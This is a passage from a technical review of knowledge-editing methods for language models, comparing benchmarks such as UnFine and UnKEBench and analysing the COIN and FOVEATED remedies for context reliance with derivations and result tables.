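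The two teams disagree about how much UnKE helps. Both tested an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B on UnKEBench's own sub-questions. Coverage rose from 17.5 to 37.1 in Wang and colleagues' test, while the equivalent ROUGE-L recall rose only from 22.9 to 24.0 in Zhou and colleagues' test. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues set aside five entries as worked examples in the prompt, and UnKE, which changes a hidden state at the end of a bare question, may have less effect when other text comes first.

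### How UnFine measures the gap

Wang and colleagues built UnFine, the benchmark behind these results, and an editor, FABLE. UnFine keeps the sub-questions that came with its UnKEBench passages and adds similar ones, written by GPT-4o, for its passages from *AKEW* (2024), so researchers can measure both kinds of recall on every passage.

Answers to the new questions could be at most 15 tokens long, and every entity in them had to appear in the passage. The questions had to sound like ones someone would ask in real life, without phrases such as "mentioned in the text". A string-matching program then checked that the answers came from the passage.

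GPT-4o also extracted the key phrases for Hit Rate from all the reference answers. Its instructions were to remove modifiers and opinions and to split an answer with several facts into separate phrases. For example, "city council member and state representative" becomes two phrases.

Another example in the same prompt splits "Local and national news outlets" into "local news outlets" and "national news outlets". The phrase "local news outlets" doesn't appear in the original, so a model that repeated the reference answer exactly would have a Hit Rate of only 50. Wang and colleagues checked the extracted phrases by string matching, which may have removed such cases.

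A larger problem is that unedited models already answer some of the questions correctly. Before any edit, Llama3-8B has a Hit Rate of 5.0 on the UnKEBench part, but 20.2 on CounterFact and 25.9 on MQuAKE. AKEW passages mix invented facts with real ones. Marek Edelman, for example, really did take part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising. A model may know that from its original training, in which case a correct answer about the uprising is no evidence that the edit worked.

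### Testing an edited model

A test that separates these possibilities needs only a few steps beyond the usual ones:

1. Write one question for each fact, with full names, and record where the answer starts in the passage.
2. Ask the unedited model every question. Report its scores, and set aside the facts it already knows.
3. Edit the model and ask the editing question to measure passage recall. If the model can't reproduce the passage, poor recall of single facts may just mean that the edit failed.
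4. Ask each question on its own, with a length limit that leaves room for the whole passage. Score the answers with Hit Rate or a judge, and report precision as well.
5. Run the recovery test, asking each question again after the text that precedes the fact. Then repeat it on the unedited model. If the probability of the right answer rises just as much there, the text may simply be helping the model to guess.
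6. Check for recitation by computing diversity for each passage and reading a sample of the answers that scored well. Count recited passages separately from direct answers.
7. Plot the results by position in the passage, and give the number of questions at each position, since few passages are long enough to have a sixth or seventh fact.

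## First explanation: the update ties a fact to everything before it

Zhou and colleagues trace context reliance to how training updates the weights. They argue that the model learns to produce a fact in response to all of the text before it, not only to the words that identify the subject. The more text comes before a fact, the more influence that text has during training.

Their example is a passage that gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later mentions that he won the 2022 World Cup. The date has nothing to do with the win, but it precedes the win every time the model trains on the passage. A model that learns to depend on the date may fail when someone asks what Messi won in 2022 without mentioning the date.

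The recovery test shows that restoring the text helps, but not how training makes the model depend on it. Zhou and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this dependence, and conclude from it that context reliance is "an inherent consequence of gradient-based optimization".

### A model small enough to solve by hand

The theorem is about a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward module. The model comes from *Scan and Snap*, a 2023 analysis of training dynamics by Yuandong Tian and colleagues. It predicts a single token in three steps:

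1. A first table of weights sets how much attention each earlier token gets, depending on the last token of the input.
2. The model adds up the earlier tokens in proportion to their attention and scales the resulting vector to length 1.
3. A second table has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row contains a score for every possible next token. The model multiplies each row by that token's share of the scaled vector and adds up the results. The totals are the logits, which the model converts into probabilities.

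Only two tokens get any real attention. The relevant token $p$ identifies what the fact is about, while the context token $q$ merely happens to be in the passage. In the Marek Edelman passage, $p$ might be "Edelman" and $q$ "London", and the target, the token to learn, would be "cardiologist". If $q$ gets $\delta$ times as much attention as $p$, their shares of the scaled vector are

$$
u_p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad u_q = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.
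$$

Before the edit, the rows of $p$ and $q$ each favour a few old answers, which have a score of $r$. The target is not among them and has a score of zero in both rows. One gradient step of size $\eta$ then raises the target's score by $\eta u_p$ in the row of $p$ and by $\eta u_q$ in the row of $q$. The target and the old answers in the row of $p$ end up with these logits:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{with } q:&\quad \text{target} = \eta u_p^2 + \eta u_q^2 = \eta, &\quad \text{old answers} &= r u_p,\\
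\text{without } q:&\quad \text{target} = \eta u_p, &\quad \text{old answers} &= r.
\end{aligned}
$$

Zhou and colleagues set $r = 1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Suppose $q$ gets as much attention as $p$, so $\delta = 1$, and the step size is 0.8. Then both shares and $r$ are 0.71.

| Input after one step | Target | Old answers of $p$ | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | Target |
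| $p$ alone | 0.57 | 0.71 | An old answer |

The step splits the new fact equally between the two rows, which each gain 0.57. Removing $q$ takes away one half. It also raises the share of $p$ from 0.71 to 1, which lifts the old answers from 0.50 to 0.71 and puts them ahead of the new one. The model therefore predicts "cardiologist" when "London" is in the input, and otherwise predicts what it already associated with Edelman.

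The derivation holds for this example. The step also adjusts the attention weights, but by an amount inversely proportional to the vocabulary size, so $\delta$ barely changes.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem allows any step size $\eta$ between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1, but this range is too wide when $q$ gets more attention than $p$ ($\delta > 1$). The proof compares the target only with the old answers of $p$, whose logit with both tokens present is $1/(1+\delta^2)$. The old answers of $q$ have a higher logit, $\delta/(1+\delta^2)$. With $\delta = 2$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the target's logit is 0.30, which is above the 0.20 for the old answers of $p$ but below the 0.40 for those of $q$, so the model predicts wrongly even with the context. The theorem should also require that $\eta$ exceed $\delta/(1+\delta^2)$. This quantity is never above 0.5, so many valid step sizes remain and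 the error matters little.

The upper limit on $\eta$ is a more serious problem. Without $q$, the target has a logit of $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the old answers have $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the failure occurs only if $\eta$ is below 1. Further steps add to the target's logit. In the example, a second step identical to the first raises it to 1.60 with $q$ and 1.13 without it, while the old answers of $p$ stay at 0.71 without $q$, so the failure disappears. The second step also barely changes the attention, because the target's scores in the two rows are already in the same ratio as the attention those tokens get.

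The theorem describes the start of an edit. After one step the target has the highest logit, but with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama3's, its probability is only about 0.002 per cent. A full edit can take up to 25 steps and raise the probability to about 99 per cent.

If the same small model trains on this one example until the target reaches 99 per cent probability, the target's logit is about 16.4 with $q$ and 11.6 without it. Without $q$, the target is still far ahead of the old answers and remains the top prediction, but its probability drops to 45 per cent. If $q$ gets twice as much attention as $p$, that probability drops to about 1 per cent.

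This result fits the recovery test quite well, since there too, the loss of probability mostly disappeared once the text was back. But it doesn't explain why edited models give wrong answers. For an old answer to win in the example with $\delta = 1$, it would need a score of about 11.6 in the row of $p$, instead of 0.71. On its own, that score would give the old answer nearly half of the probability. Some false facts in AKEW may contradict beliefs that strong, but such a strong belief seems less likely for a detail such as how long Maurice Le Boucher has played the organ.

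Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a single step, and say it is unclear whether more steps would amplify, mitigate or reshape context reliance. More steps mitigate it in their model, but more training did not remove the positional decline in their experiments, so the decline must have some cause beyond the effect in the theorem.

The theorem also does not account for position. To do so, its single context token would have to be replaced by a growing set of tokens. If each one drew as much attention as $p$, the share of $p$ would fall from 0.71 with one context token to 0.50 with three and 0.33 with eight, and later facts would depend more on their context. But attention may not follow this pattern in a real model. A late sentence that names its subject could direct most of the attention to that subject, however much text came before. Measuring attention to the subject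 at different positions in the passage would help settle this.

The theorem differs from an actual edit in two more ways. In the theorem, only $q$ is removed and the rest of the input, including the last token, stays the same, whereas a user's question is worded differently and ends differently. The edit in the theorem also updates the attention and output tables, while the FT editor in the experiments changes a feed-forward module, which the small model lacks.

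The phrase "inherent consequence" is therefore too strong. The proof shows that one gradient step can make a prediction depend on irrelevant context in a very simple model with suitable settings. It doesn't show that gradient descent must do this, or that the failure remains after a full edit. Still, a gradient step does strengthen the link between the target and everything the model attended to, relevant or not. If that causes the failure, training the model to predict the fact without the earlier text should help.

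### How COIN trains on shorter contexts

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, COIN, is short for context-independent editing. It keeps the passage loss and adds two terms:

$$
L_{\text{COIN}} = L + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{cons}}.
$$

The alignment term $L_{\text{align}}$ deals with the context. At each position in the passage, the model predicts the next token twice, once from all the text so far and once from only the last $k$ tokens. The term measures how far the second prediction is from the first:

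$$
L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t;\theta)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{\max(1,\,t-k+1)},\dots,x_t;\theta)\Big).
$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree. It is large when the model gives a token high probability from the full context but little from the short one. Suppose the model gives "cardiologist" 99 per cent from the full text and 5 per cent from the last few tokens. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.9. It falls to about 0.64 if the probability from the short context rises to 50 per cent. The passage loss for this token is only 0.01, so once the model has memorised the passage, most of the remaining loss comes from the alignment term.

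Zhou and colleagues use a window of $k = 5$ tokens and an alignment weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ for instruction-tuned models, and $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ for pretrained models.

In the small model above, training without $q$ would put the whole update into the row of $p$, as the theorem requires. COIN's window is cruder because it selects text by distance, not relevance. If each word is one token, the five tokens before "cardiologist" are "He also worked as a". The window leaves out "London" but also "Edelman", so the alignment term alone teaches the model to predict "cardiologist" after these words regardless of who "he" is.

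This resembles the experiment with separate sentences, which also trained the model on text with unexplained pronouns. Unlike that experiment, COIN also trains on the full passage, so the model can still learn whose profession it is. But the edit could affect answers about other people.

The consistency term $L_{\text{cons}}$ is meant to protect other knowledge. Before any edits, Zhou and colleagues run Wikipedia text through the model and collect 100,000 of the vectors that enter the weight matrix they plan to edit. If $K_0$ contains these vectors as columns, $W_0$ is the original matrix and $W$ the edited one, the term is

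$$
L_{\text{cons}} = \lVert (W - W_0)\,K_0 K_0^{\top} \rVert_F^2,
$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ and the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. The product $K_0K_0^{\top}$ can be computed once and reused, so an edit doesn't need to process the Wikipedia text again.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as equivalent to penalising the change in the matrix's outputs, $(W-W_0)K_0$. The two penalties are zero for the same edits but otherwise differ, because the extra factor of $K_0^{\top}$ in COIN's version penalises changes on the most common kinds of input much more heavily, relative to rarer ones. The best weight for the term ranges from $\beta = 0.5$ for Llama3 to 0.0003 for Qwen2.5, so it will probably need tuning for each new model.

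The alignment term slows each edit because a 100-token passage with a five-token window adds over 90 short inputs to every training step. Zhou and colleagues consider this worthwhile, but they suspect that any remedy applied only at editing time will require a lot of computation, and that a proper solution may need a different training objective or architecture.

### What COIN improved

COIN cut FT's positional decline from 41.8 to 22.9 per cent on ROUGE and from 30.5 to 19.1 per cent on embedding similarity.

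Zhou and colleagues state in their abstract that COIN reduces context reliance by 45.2 per cent. This figure is the relative reduction in positional decline, from 41.8 to 22.9. The gap in the recovery test would measure context reliance directly, but they do not report it for models edited with COIN. Positional decline could have shrunk without any change in that gap, for instance if the edited model gave shorter answers to the later questions and lost fewer points for unneeded words.

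They call the remaining decline slight, but it is more than half the original decline. They attribute it to using a fixed window when some facts need more context than others. Context reliance may also be only one of several causes.

The other headline figure, a 23.6 per cent improvement in "editing success rate" over strong baselines, is also a relative change. It comes from instruction-tuned Llama3 on UnKEBench, where the ROUGE-L F1 score rose from 36.0 with FT to 44.5 with COIN, a gain of 8.5 points. The introduction gives 25.6 per cent for the same claim, which matches the gain in precision on that test. COIN had the best F1 score in all twelve combinations of model and test. The largest relative improvement was 23.6 per cent and the smallest was 3.5 per cent, with absolute gains of 1.7 to 10.2 points.

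Zhou and colleagues removed each term in turn to find out which one is responsible. The table shows F1 for the instruction-tuned models, with ROUGE-L recall in brackets. "Statements" are AKEW's unfinished sentences, and "questions" are the same items phrased as ordinary questions.

| Training objective | Llama3, statements | Llama3, questions | Llama3, UnKEBench | Qwen2.5, statements | Qwen2.5, questions | Qwen2.5, UnKEBench |
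|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage loss only (FT) | 51.8 (58.1) | 42.8 (60.9) | 36.0 (57.3) | 45.9 (61.1) | 43.4 (70.6) | 31.0 (71.8) |
| With consistency term | 51.8 (56.3) | 45.0 (62.1) | 40.7 (58.8) | 46.4 (57.4) | 45.4 (69.9) | 32.7 (70.7) |
| With alignment term | 58.6 (71.1) | 42.5 (63.3) | 39.2 (63.6) | 53.9 (78.5) | 42.6 (76.7) | 33.0 (76.9) |
| With both (COIN) | 60.2 (67.2) | 47.0 (66.9) | 44.5 (64.6) | 52.5 (64.7) | 47.5 (73.1) | 35.3 (75.7) |

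The alignment term raises recall in all six columns. On unfinished statements it also raises F1 by 7 to 8 points. On ordinary AKEW questions, however, F1 drops slightly for both models because the answers include more unneeded words, which lowers precision.

The consistency term has nearly the opposite effect. Adding it to FT hardly changes recall but makes answers to questions more precise. Much of COIN's advantage on ordinary questions therefore depends on a term that has nothing to do with context. For Qwen2.5, adding it to the alignment term also lowers recall on unfinished statements from 78.5 to 64.7, although the paper calls the loss slight.

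The alignment term probably helps more with unfinished statements because they resemble the windows it trains on. The passage about Blanchette Brunoy says she "gained recognition for her talent and dedication to her craft". The test statement "Brunoy gained recognition for" ends in the same three words as the training window, and the model edited with COIN completes it perfectly. A question such as "What was Brunoy known for?" would share much less of the wording. These gains may partly come from training on short prompts that resemble the test.

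Zhou and colleagues also tested windows of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens on AKEW and found that recall tended to fall as the window grew, especially for unfinished statements. The context-reliance account would predict this, because a longer window contains more of the passage, so the model's prediction from it is closer to the full-context one and the alignment term has less to correct. But an explanation based on similar wording would predict the same trend. The shortest window tested also gave the best results, so an even shorter one might work better.

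COIN also scored higher than FT on MQuAKE, averaging 75.9 to FT's 71.7. Each MQuAKE edit is a single short statement with little preceding context, so this improvement is hard to attribute to reduced context reliance. The score is also lenient, since a new answer counts as a success if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old one. FT produced the exact new answer only 5.6 per cent of the time.

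### What happened when others rebuilt COIN

Two other teams have tested different versions of COIN, both named COIN\*, and neither version is clearly the full method.

Liu and colleagues wrote their own implementation of COIN because no official code was available. They kept the training on both long and short contexts and removed what they call "additional context data augmentation". This is puzzling because COIN as published has no such component. They do not say whether they kept the consistency term.

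In their version, Wu and colleagues omit the consistency term and the rule that stops training at a low loss, because such safeguards could be added to any editor and would complicate the comparison. Their version applies the alignment term to at most 12 positions per passage, whereas the original uses every position. It also edits layer 8 instead of layer 21 and includes the editing question in the full context.

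In tests by Liu and colleagues, COIN\* recalled many more single facts than FT-M on three of four models. The table gives the FT-M score first, then the COIN\* score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge where guessing would score about 25.

| Model | Single facts | Diversity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 | 53.6 → 73.4 | 49.8 → 17.4 | 67.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23.1 → 53.4 | 84.2 → 56.5 | 70.2 → 65.9 |
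| Qwen3 | 20.5 → 35.5 | 86.4 → 81.6 | 67.8 → 67.5 |
| Gemma2 | 19.1 → 18.5 | 80.4 → 81.3 | 72.6 → 70.1 |

The Llama3.1 result looks best on recall and worst on everything else. The model often recites the passage, which COIN was supposed to stop, and its general knowledge drops sharply, to 35.0. The consistency term is meant to prevent such damage, so the drop would count seriously against COIN if this version included the term, but would be fairly unsurprising if it didn't.

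Recitation can't explain all of the gains. On Qwen3, COIN\* recalled 15 points more than FT-M and lost only about 5 points of diversity. It also held up reasonably well when Liu and colleagues made 100 edits in a row to Qwen2.5. It recalled 33.9 per cent of single facts, compared with 25.9 for FT-M and 16.1 for LoRA, though its diversity was again much lower than FT-M's.

A model that could state a fact could not always combine it with others. On the passage version of MQuAKE, Llama3.1 answered 75.7 per cent of single-fact questions after COIN\* and 57.9 per cent after FT-M. On questions that combine the facts, FT-M did better, with 28.7 per cent against 12.0 per cent for COIN\*.

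Wu and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the alignment term, at least for one model. These are their ROUGE-L scores on questions about single facts:

| Model and source of passages | FT-M | COIN\* | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, UnKEBench | 23.2 | 36.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 39.0 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 42.0 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama3.1, UnKEBench | 35.3 | 36.8 | 39.2 |
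| Llama3.1, CounterFact | 50.9 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama3.1, MQuAKE | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 |

On Qwen2.5, COIN\* scores 11 to 14 points higher than FT-M. But COIN\* used a learning rate five times as high, with 25 training steps instead of 40, so the alignment term may have contributed little. On Llama3.1, where both editors changed the same weight matrix with the same learning rate for 40 steps, COIN\*'s lead is only 0.7 to 1.5 points, which is very small given standard errors of 0.7 to 1.1 points on each score. Wu and colleagues chose the settings by COIN\*'s performance on 100 sample passages, so they weren't unfair to it.

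The positional decline on Llama3.1 is also almost the same with either editor, averaging about 29 per cent between the first question and the fifth. The original paper, by contrast, reported a reduction of nearly half.

LoRA beat COIN\* in every row of the table, even though it has no term to discourage context reliance. In the original experiments, COIN beat LoRA throughout. LoRA had an advantage in the new comparison because it could change every layer, while COIN\* could change only one matrix, but the reversal suggests that the learning rate and the choice of which weights to change can matter at least as much as the treatment of context.

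These results are evidence against using the alignment term sparsely and on its own, and weaker evidence against COIN as a whole. In the original ablations, the term improved F1 on ordinary AKEW questions only when combined with the consistency term. Limiting it to 12 positions could have weakened it further. A 100-token passage has 99 positions, so those 12 could easily exclude the tokens that state a particular fact.

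The evidence on general abilities is mixed for similar reasons. On six standard benchmarks, Wu and colleagues measured a drop in Qwen2.5's average from 78.2 to 74.8 after COIN\*, while FT-M left it at 78.3. The higher learning rate could explain this drop. Llama3.1's average fell only from 61.1 to 59.7. This small drop doesn't contradict the severe damage Liu and colleagues found, because the unedited Llama3.1 scored just 32.2 on MMLU under Wu and colleagues' scoring method, which left little room for a fall.

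COIN\* also left room for improvement on single facts. Wu and colleagues raised its scores in every row of the same experiments by adding their own method, which shifts the positions of the earlier text during training.

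## Second explanation: earlier text makes later facts look already learned

Wu and colleagues argue that edited models recall facts from late in the passage badly because the edit never taught those facts properly. When training reaches a late fact, the model has already been given the correct text of most of the passage, so it can often predict what comes next before any weight has changed. The loss therefore starts low and produces only small changes to the weights. They call this context-induced difficulty underestimation. They compare context reliance to underfitting, whereas others describe it as overfitting to the passage.

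### How a low loss weakens training

The argument is easiest to follow for a single token. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives the right token, and let the margin $m$ be its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss and its slope are then

$$
\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}) = -\log p, \qquad -\ell'(m) = 1-p.
$$

The slope measures how much the loss falls when the margin rises a little, so it is the strength of the training signal. Suppose an unedited model gives "cardiologist" a probability of 90 per cent after the first sentences about Marek Edelman, but 2 per cent after a bare question about what Edelman did in medicine. Training on the passage gives a signal of 0.10 for this word, while training on the bare question would give 0.98.

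The effect is this strong only if the context makes the fact nearly certain. If the context lowers a token's loss from 3 to 2, the token's probability rises from 5 to 14 per cent and the signal drops only from 0.95 to 0.86. To bring the token to 99 per cent, an edit must raise the margin by 7.5 starting from a loss of 3 and by 6.4 starting from a loss of 2, which is about 15 per cent less. The explanation therefore works only if the loss falls a long way on the words that carry facts, and a loss that merely falls along the passage is not enough.

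### Loss by position before any edit

Wu and colleagues measured the loss of an unedited Qwen2.5-7B on the UnFine passages and found that it fell clearly towards later positions. The passages are supposed to contain new information throughout, so the model shouldn't already know the later facts better than the earlier ones.

Late sentences could still be easier to predict regardless of their position. The Edelman passage, for instance, ends with vague praise that a model could predict without knowing much about him. To check this, Wu and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each passage at random and measured the loss again. They replaced the editing question with "Introduce X" in both conditions, because the original question might not suit the new order. The loss still fell with position in all three parts of the benchmark. A shuffled sentence is equally likely to land anywhere, so the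 remaining fall in loss must come from the amount of text before each sentence.

*Forgetting Transformer* (2025), a paper on a new form of attention, relies on the same reasoning. Its training texts are rotated at random, so all positions are about equally hard on average. If the loss is lower at the 100th token than at the 90th, the ten extra tokens of context must have helped.

The slope is a general property of language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, observed that later tokens are easier to predict in ordinary text, and measured how well a model uses context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses a score of this kind. The slope that Wu and colleagues found in editing passages is therefore to be expected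 in almost any text.

This is consistent with their account, which doesn't require anything unusual about these passages. But the curve averages the loss over all tokens, including those that carry no fact. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, parts of the attention module that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Once a passage has named an orchestra or a church, a model can easily complete the name when it appears again. This lowers the average loss late in the passage, even though an invented age or date may be as hard to predict there as in the first sentence.

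A sharper test would measure the loss on each fact's answer twice before the edit, once after the preceding text and once after the question alone. If this explanation is right, the facts with the largest gap between the two losses should be the hardest to recall after the edit, even among facts at the same position. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they measured the slope on only one model.

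Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, provide more direct evidence that context can remove a training signal. They wrote 75 invented news items, such as one in which mathematicians define the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$. They had Qwen2.5 models generate questions and answers about each item, then fine-tuned the models on these pairs. The larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt, at least in mathematics and coding. But when the same pairs followed the news item in the training conversation, the models learned almost nothing.

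Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. They think the news makes the answers predictable, so the model has little left to learn from them. Their setup is more extreme than an editing passage because the news item states or directly implies the answer, whereas the sentences about London and the uprising make "cardiologist" at most a little more likely. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how strong it is in an ordinary passage.

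### How a model encodes position

The remedy, FOVEATED, makes the earlier text less reliable during training by disturbing the model's information about where that text is. The model uses earlier text through attention modules, which compute a query and a key, both lists of numbers, at every position. An attention module scores each earlier position by comparing its key with the current position's query, and takes more information from positions with higher scores.

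Without anything further, the score would be the same whether a word stood two tokens back or two hundred. Most current models solve this with rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$, both of length $d$, the score is

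$$
a_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{r=1}^{d/2} q_{t,r}^{\top}\,\mathrm{Rot}\big(\omega_r(s-t)\big)\,k_{s,r},
$$

where $q_{t,r}$ and $k_{s,r}$ are the $r$-th pairs before turning, and $\mathrm{Rot}$ turns an arrow by the given angle. Only the distance $s-t$ matters, because turning both arrows by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the usual formula, in this notation $\omega_r = b^{-2(r-1)/d}$, where $b$ is a constant called the base. With $b = 10{,}000$ and $d = 128$, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to turn a full circle. Moving a key by a token or two therefore changes the fast pairs a lot and the slow ones hardly at all.

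Others had already used such shifts to train models on long documents. In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) pick a random point in a text, add an offset to the position of every token after it, and train the model to make the same predictions as it does without the offset. They wanted the model to find information equally well anywhere in a document. Wu and colleagues use the shift for a different purpose and train on the words of the passage instead of the model's own unshifted predictions.

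### Shifting the keys of earlier sentences

FOVEATED takes its name from the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees sharply. Each training step of a direct-optimisation editor goes as follows:

1. Choose a target sentence. Treat the editing question and each earlier sentence as a separate block.
2. For each block, draw a number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and round it to a whole number of positions.
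3. Run the model on the full correct text with the keys of each block moved by that block's offset. Leave all queries in place, along with the keys of the target sentence and the key at the position that predicts its first token.
4. Compute the loss on the target sentence only.
5. Do the same for every other sentence, average the losses, and update the weights. Draw new offsets for the next step.

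After the edit, the shifts stop and the model uses its normal positions again, so answering a question costs no more than before.

If the target is the sentence about Edelman's medical career, the three blocks are the editing question and the first two sentences. They might move by 1, 0 and −2 positions. All their words remain, so the model can work out who "he" is. This is an advantage over training on each sentence separately.

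The average gives each sentence a weight in proportion to its length. If sentence $i$ has $n_i$ of the passage's $N$ tokens, and $\ell_i(\theta, D_i)$ is its average loss per token under the offsets $D_i$, the objective is

$$
L_{\text{FOVEATED}}(\theta) = \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{N}\;\mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[\ell_i(\theta, D_i)\big],
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random offsets. With all offsets at zero, this is exactly the ordinary passage loss.

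If the query and key before turning stay the same, an offset multiplies the contribution of pair $r$ to the score by roughly $e^{-\sigma^2\omega_r^2/2}$ on average. With $\sigma = 1$, the value in most experiments with direct-optimisation editors, this leaves about 60 per cent of the fastest pair's contribution and over 99 per cent for a pair that turns a tenth as fast. With $\sigma = 16$, the value for locate-then-edit editors, the fastest pair's contribution averages to practically zero, and the slower pair keeps 28 per cent of its contribution.

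### What the shift does to the loss

Wu and colleagues prove a formula for the loss under random shifts. Let $m_0$ be a token's margin with normal positions, $m_D$ its margin under offsets $D$, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the shifts lower the margin on average. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(m_D)] = \ell(m_0 - \Delta) + R, \qquad R \ge 0.
$$

The term $R$ measures inconsistency and is zero only if the model gives the right token the same probability under every shift. For example, a token might have a margin of 2 with normal positions, while the shifts produce two equally likely views with margins of 0 and 2.

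| View | Margin | Probability of right token | Loss | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal positions | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Shifted, first view | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Shifted, second view | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Average of the shifted views | 1 | 69% | 0.410 | 0.31 |

The average margin drops from 2 to 1, so $\Delta = 1$. The loss in the table is 0.410, over three times the original, and the average training signal is 2.6 times as strong. Of that loss, 0.313 is what a token with a steady margin of 1 would have. The remaining 0.097 is $R$, the extra loss from being sure in one view and unsure in the other. The model can lower the 0.313 by raising the margin in general, and $R$ by making its prediction depend less on where the earlier text seems to be.

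The formula is correct, but it would hold for any random disturbance of the model, even one unrelated to context. Only the claim that $\Delta$ is positive is specific to this account. It means that the earlier text supports the right token and the shifts weaken that support. Wu and colleagues prove this under the assumption that every block supports the right token through each of its rotating pairs. This is a strong assumption for a real passage, where an earlier sentence may well make a rival answer more likely. They also derive a weaker condition that allows for exceptions, but don't check whether real edits satisfy it.

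In practice, the shifts generally raised the loss of unedited Qwen2.5 on these passages. This doesn't prove that they removed a shortcut, because slightly wrong positions are also likely to make a model predict worse. The theorem also concerns predictions made with the earlier text moved, whereas a user's question comes without the passage. Only the experiments can show whether training with the text moved helps a model answer such questions.

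### The version for locate-then-edit editors

Locate-then-edit editors need a different arrangement because they optimise a hidden state before changing the weights. Wu and colleagues borrow a two-stage design from FABLE, an editor by Wang and colleagues that writes single facts into layers 4 to 6 and then the passage into layer 7. FABLE takes its single facts from questions and answers written by GPT-4o, while FOVEATED uses the passage's own sentences.

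In the first stage, gradient descent finds a separate shift $\delta$ in the layer 6 feed-forward output for each sentence. It trains $\delta$ to make that sentence likely while the keys of the earlier text vary as before. The editor adds $\delta$ at the tokens of the editing question that become much more predictable when the passage is in the prompt. These tokens tend to name the subject. Because all sentences share them, the editor also adds a temporary position that carries a sentence-specific state. It then writes the results for all sentences into layers 4 to 6 together, using AlphaEdit's projection to protect existing knowledge.

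In the second stage, μKE or UnKE edits layer 7 on the whole passage as usual, with an added penalty for changing what the first stage stored.

### What FOVEATED improved

Wu and colleagues added FOVEATED to each of their five editors. ROUGE-L recall on questions about single facts rose in all 30 combinations of editor, model and benchmark part, by 4.4 points on average. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5 without and with FOVEATED.

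| Editor | UnKEBench | CounterFact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40.8 → 53.4 | 56.7 → 63.6 | 55.7 → 63.3 |
| COIN\* | 36.8 → 43.9 | 52.4 → 55.1 | 53.0 → 56.0 |
| FT-M | 23.2 → 26.8 | 39.0 → 44.1 | 42.0 → 46.1 |
| μKE | 24.4 → 29.9 | 33.1 → 38.4 | 35.7 → 38.1 |
| UnKE | 24.8 → 29.7 | 31.7 → 38.6 | 33.6 → 35.5 |

Most of these gains are several times the standard errors, which are about one point or less. The gains are smaller on Llama3.1, where the three direct-optimisation editors improved by 3.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 on Qwen2.5. The weakest result is for μKE on Llama3.1 and CounterFact, where ROUGE-L rose by 0.5 and Hit Rate fell from 42.3 to 40.5.

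Passage recall hardly changed for the original editing question. For paraphrases of that question, it rose in 19 of 20 cases, by 8.4 points on average. The largest increase was for LoRA on Qwen2.5 and CounterFact, from 66.5 to 95.9. Before this, rewording the question often stopped the model from producing a passage it could recite perfectly.

On Llama3.1, the alignment term adds next to nothing to FOVEATED. That term is the only difference between COIN\* and FT-M there, and with FOVEATED added to both, COIN\* is ahead by just 0.3 to 0.4 points, well within the standard errors. FOVEATED does improve COIN\*, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the two remedies complement each other, but the Llama3.1 results suggest otherwise.

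Some of the improved answers get the subject's name wrong. Qwen2.5 edited with μKE and FOVEATED correctly gives Henry Feilden's age when he was elected to the local council, but calls him "Henry Fe". It also names the right sport for the footballer Andreas Ivanschitz, but calls him "Andreas Ivansitz". With UnKE and FOVEATED, Leona Detiège becomes "Leona Det". Scores based on the answer alone don't reflect these errors.

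On one A100 graphics processor, the method increased the time per edit from 3 to 14 seconds for FT-M and from 6 to 21 seconds for μKE. FABLE took over five minutes per edit on the same type of processor in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The effects on general ability were mixed. Wu and colleagues averaged scores on six standard benchmarks after editing on the UnKEBench part:

| Editor | Qwen2.5 (78.2 before editing) | Llama3.1 (61.1 before editing) |
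|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 78.3 → 77.0 | 62.0 → 60.4 |
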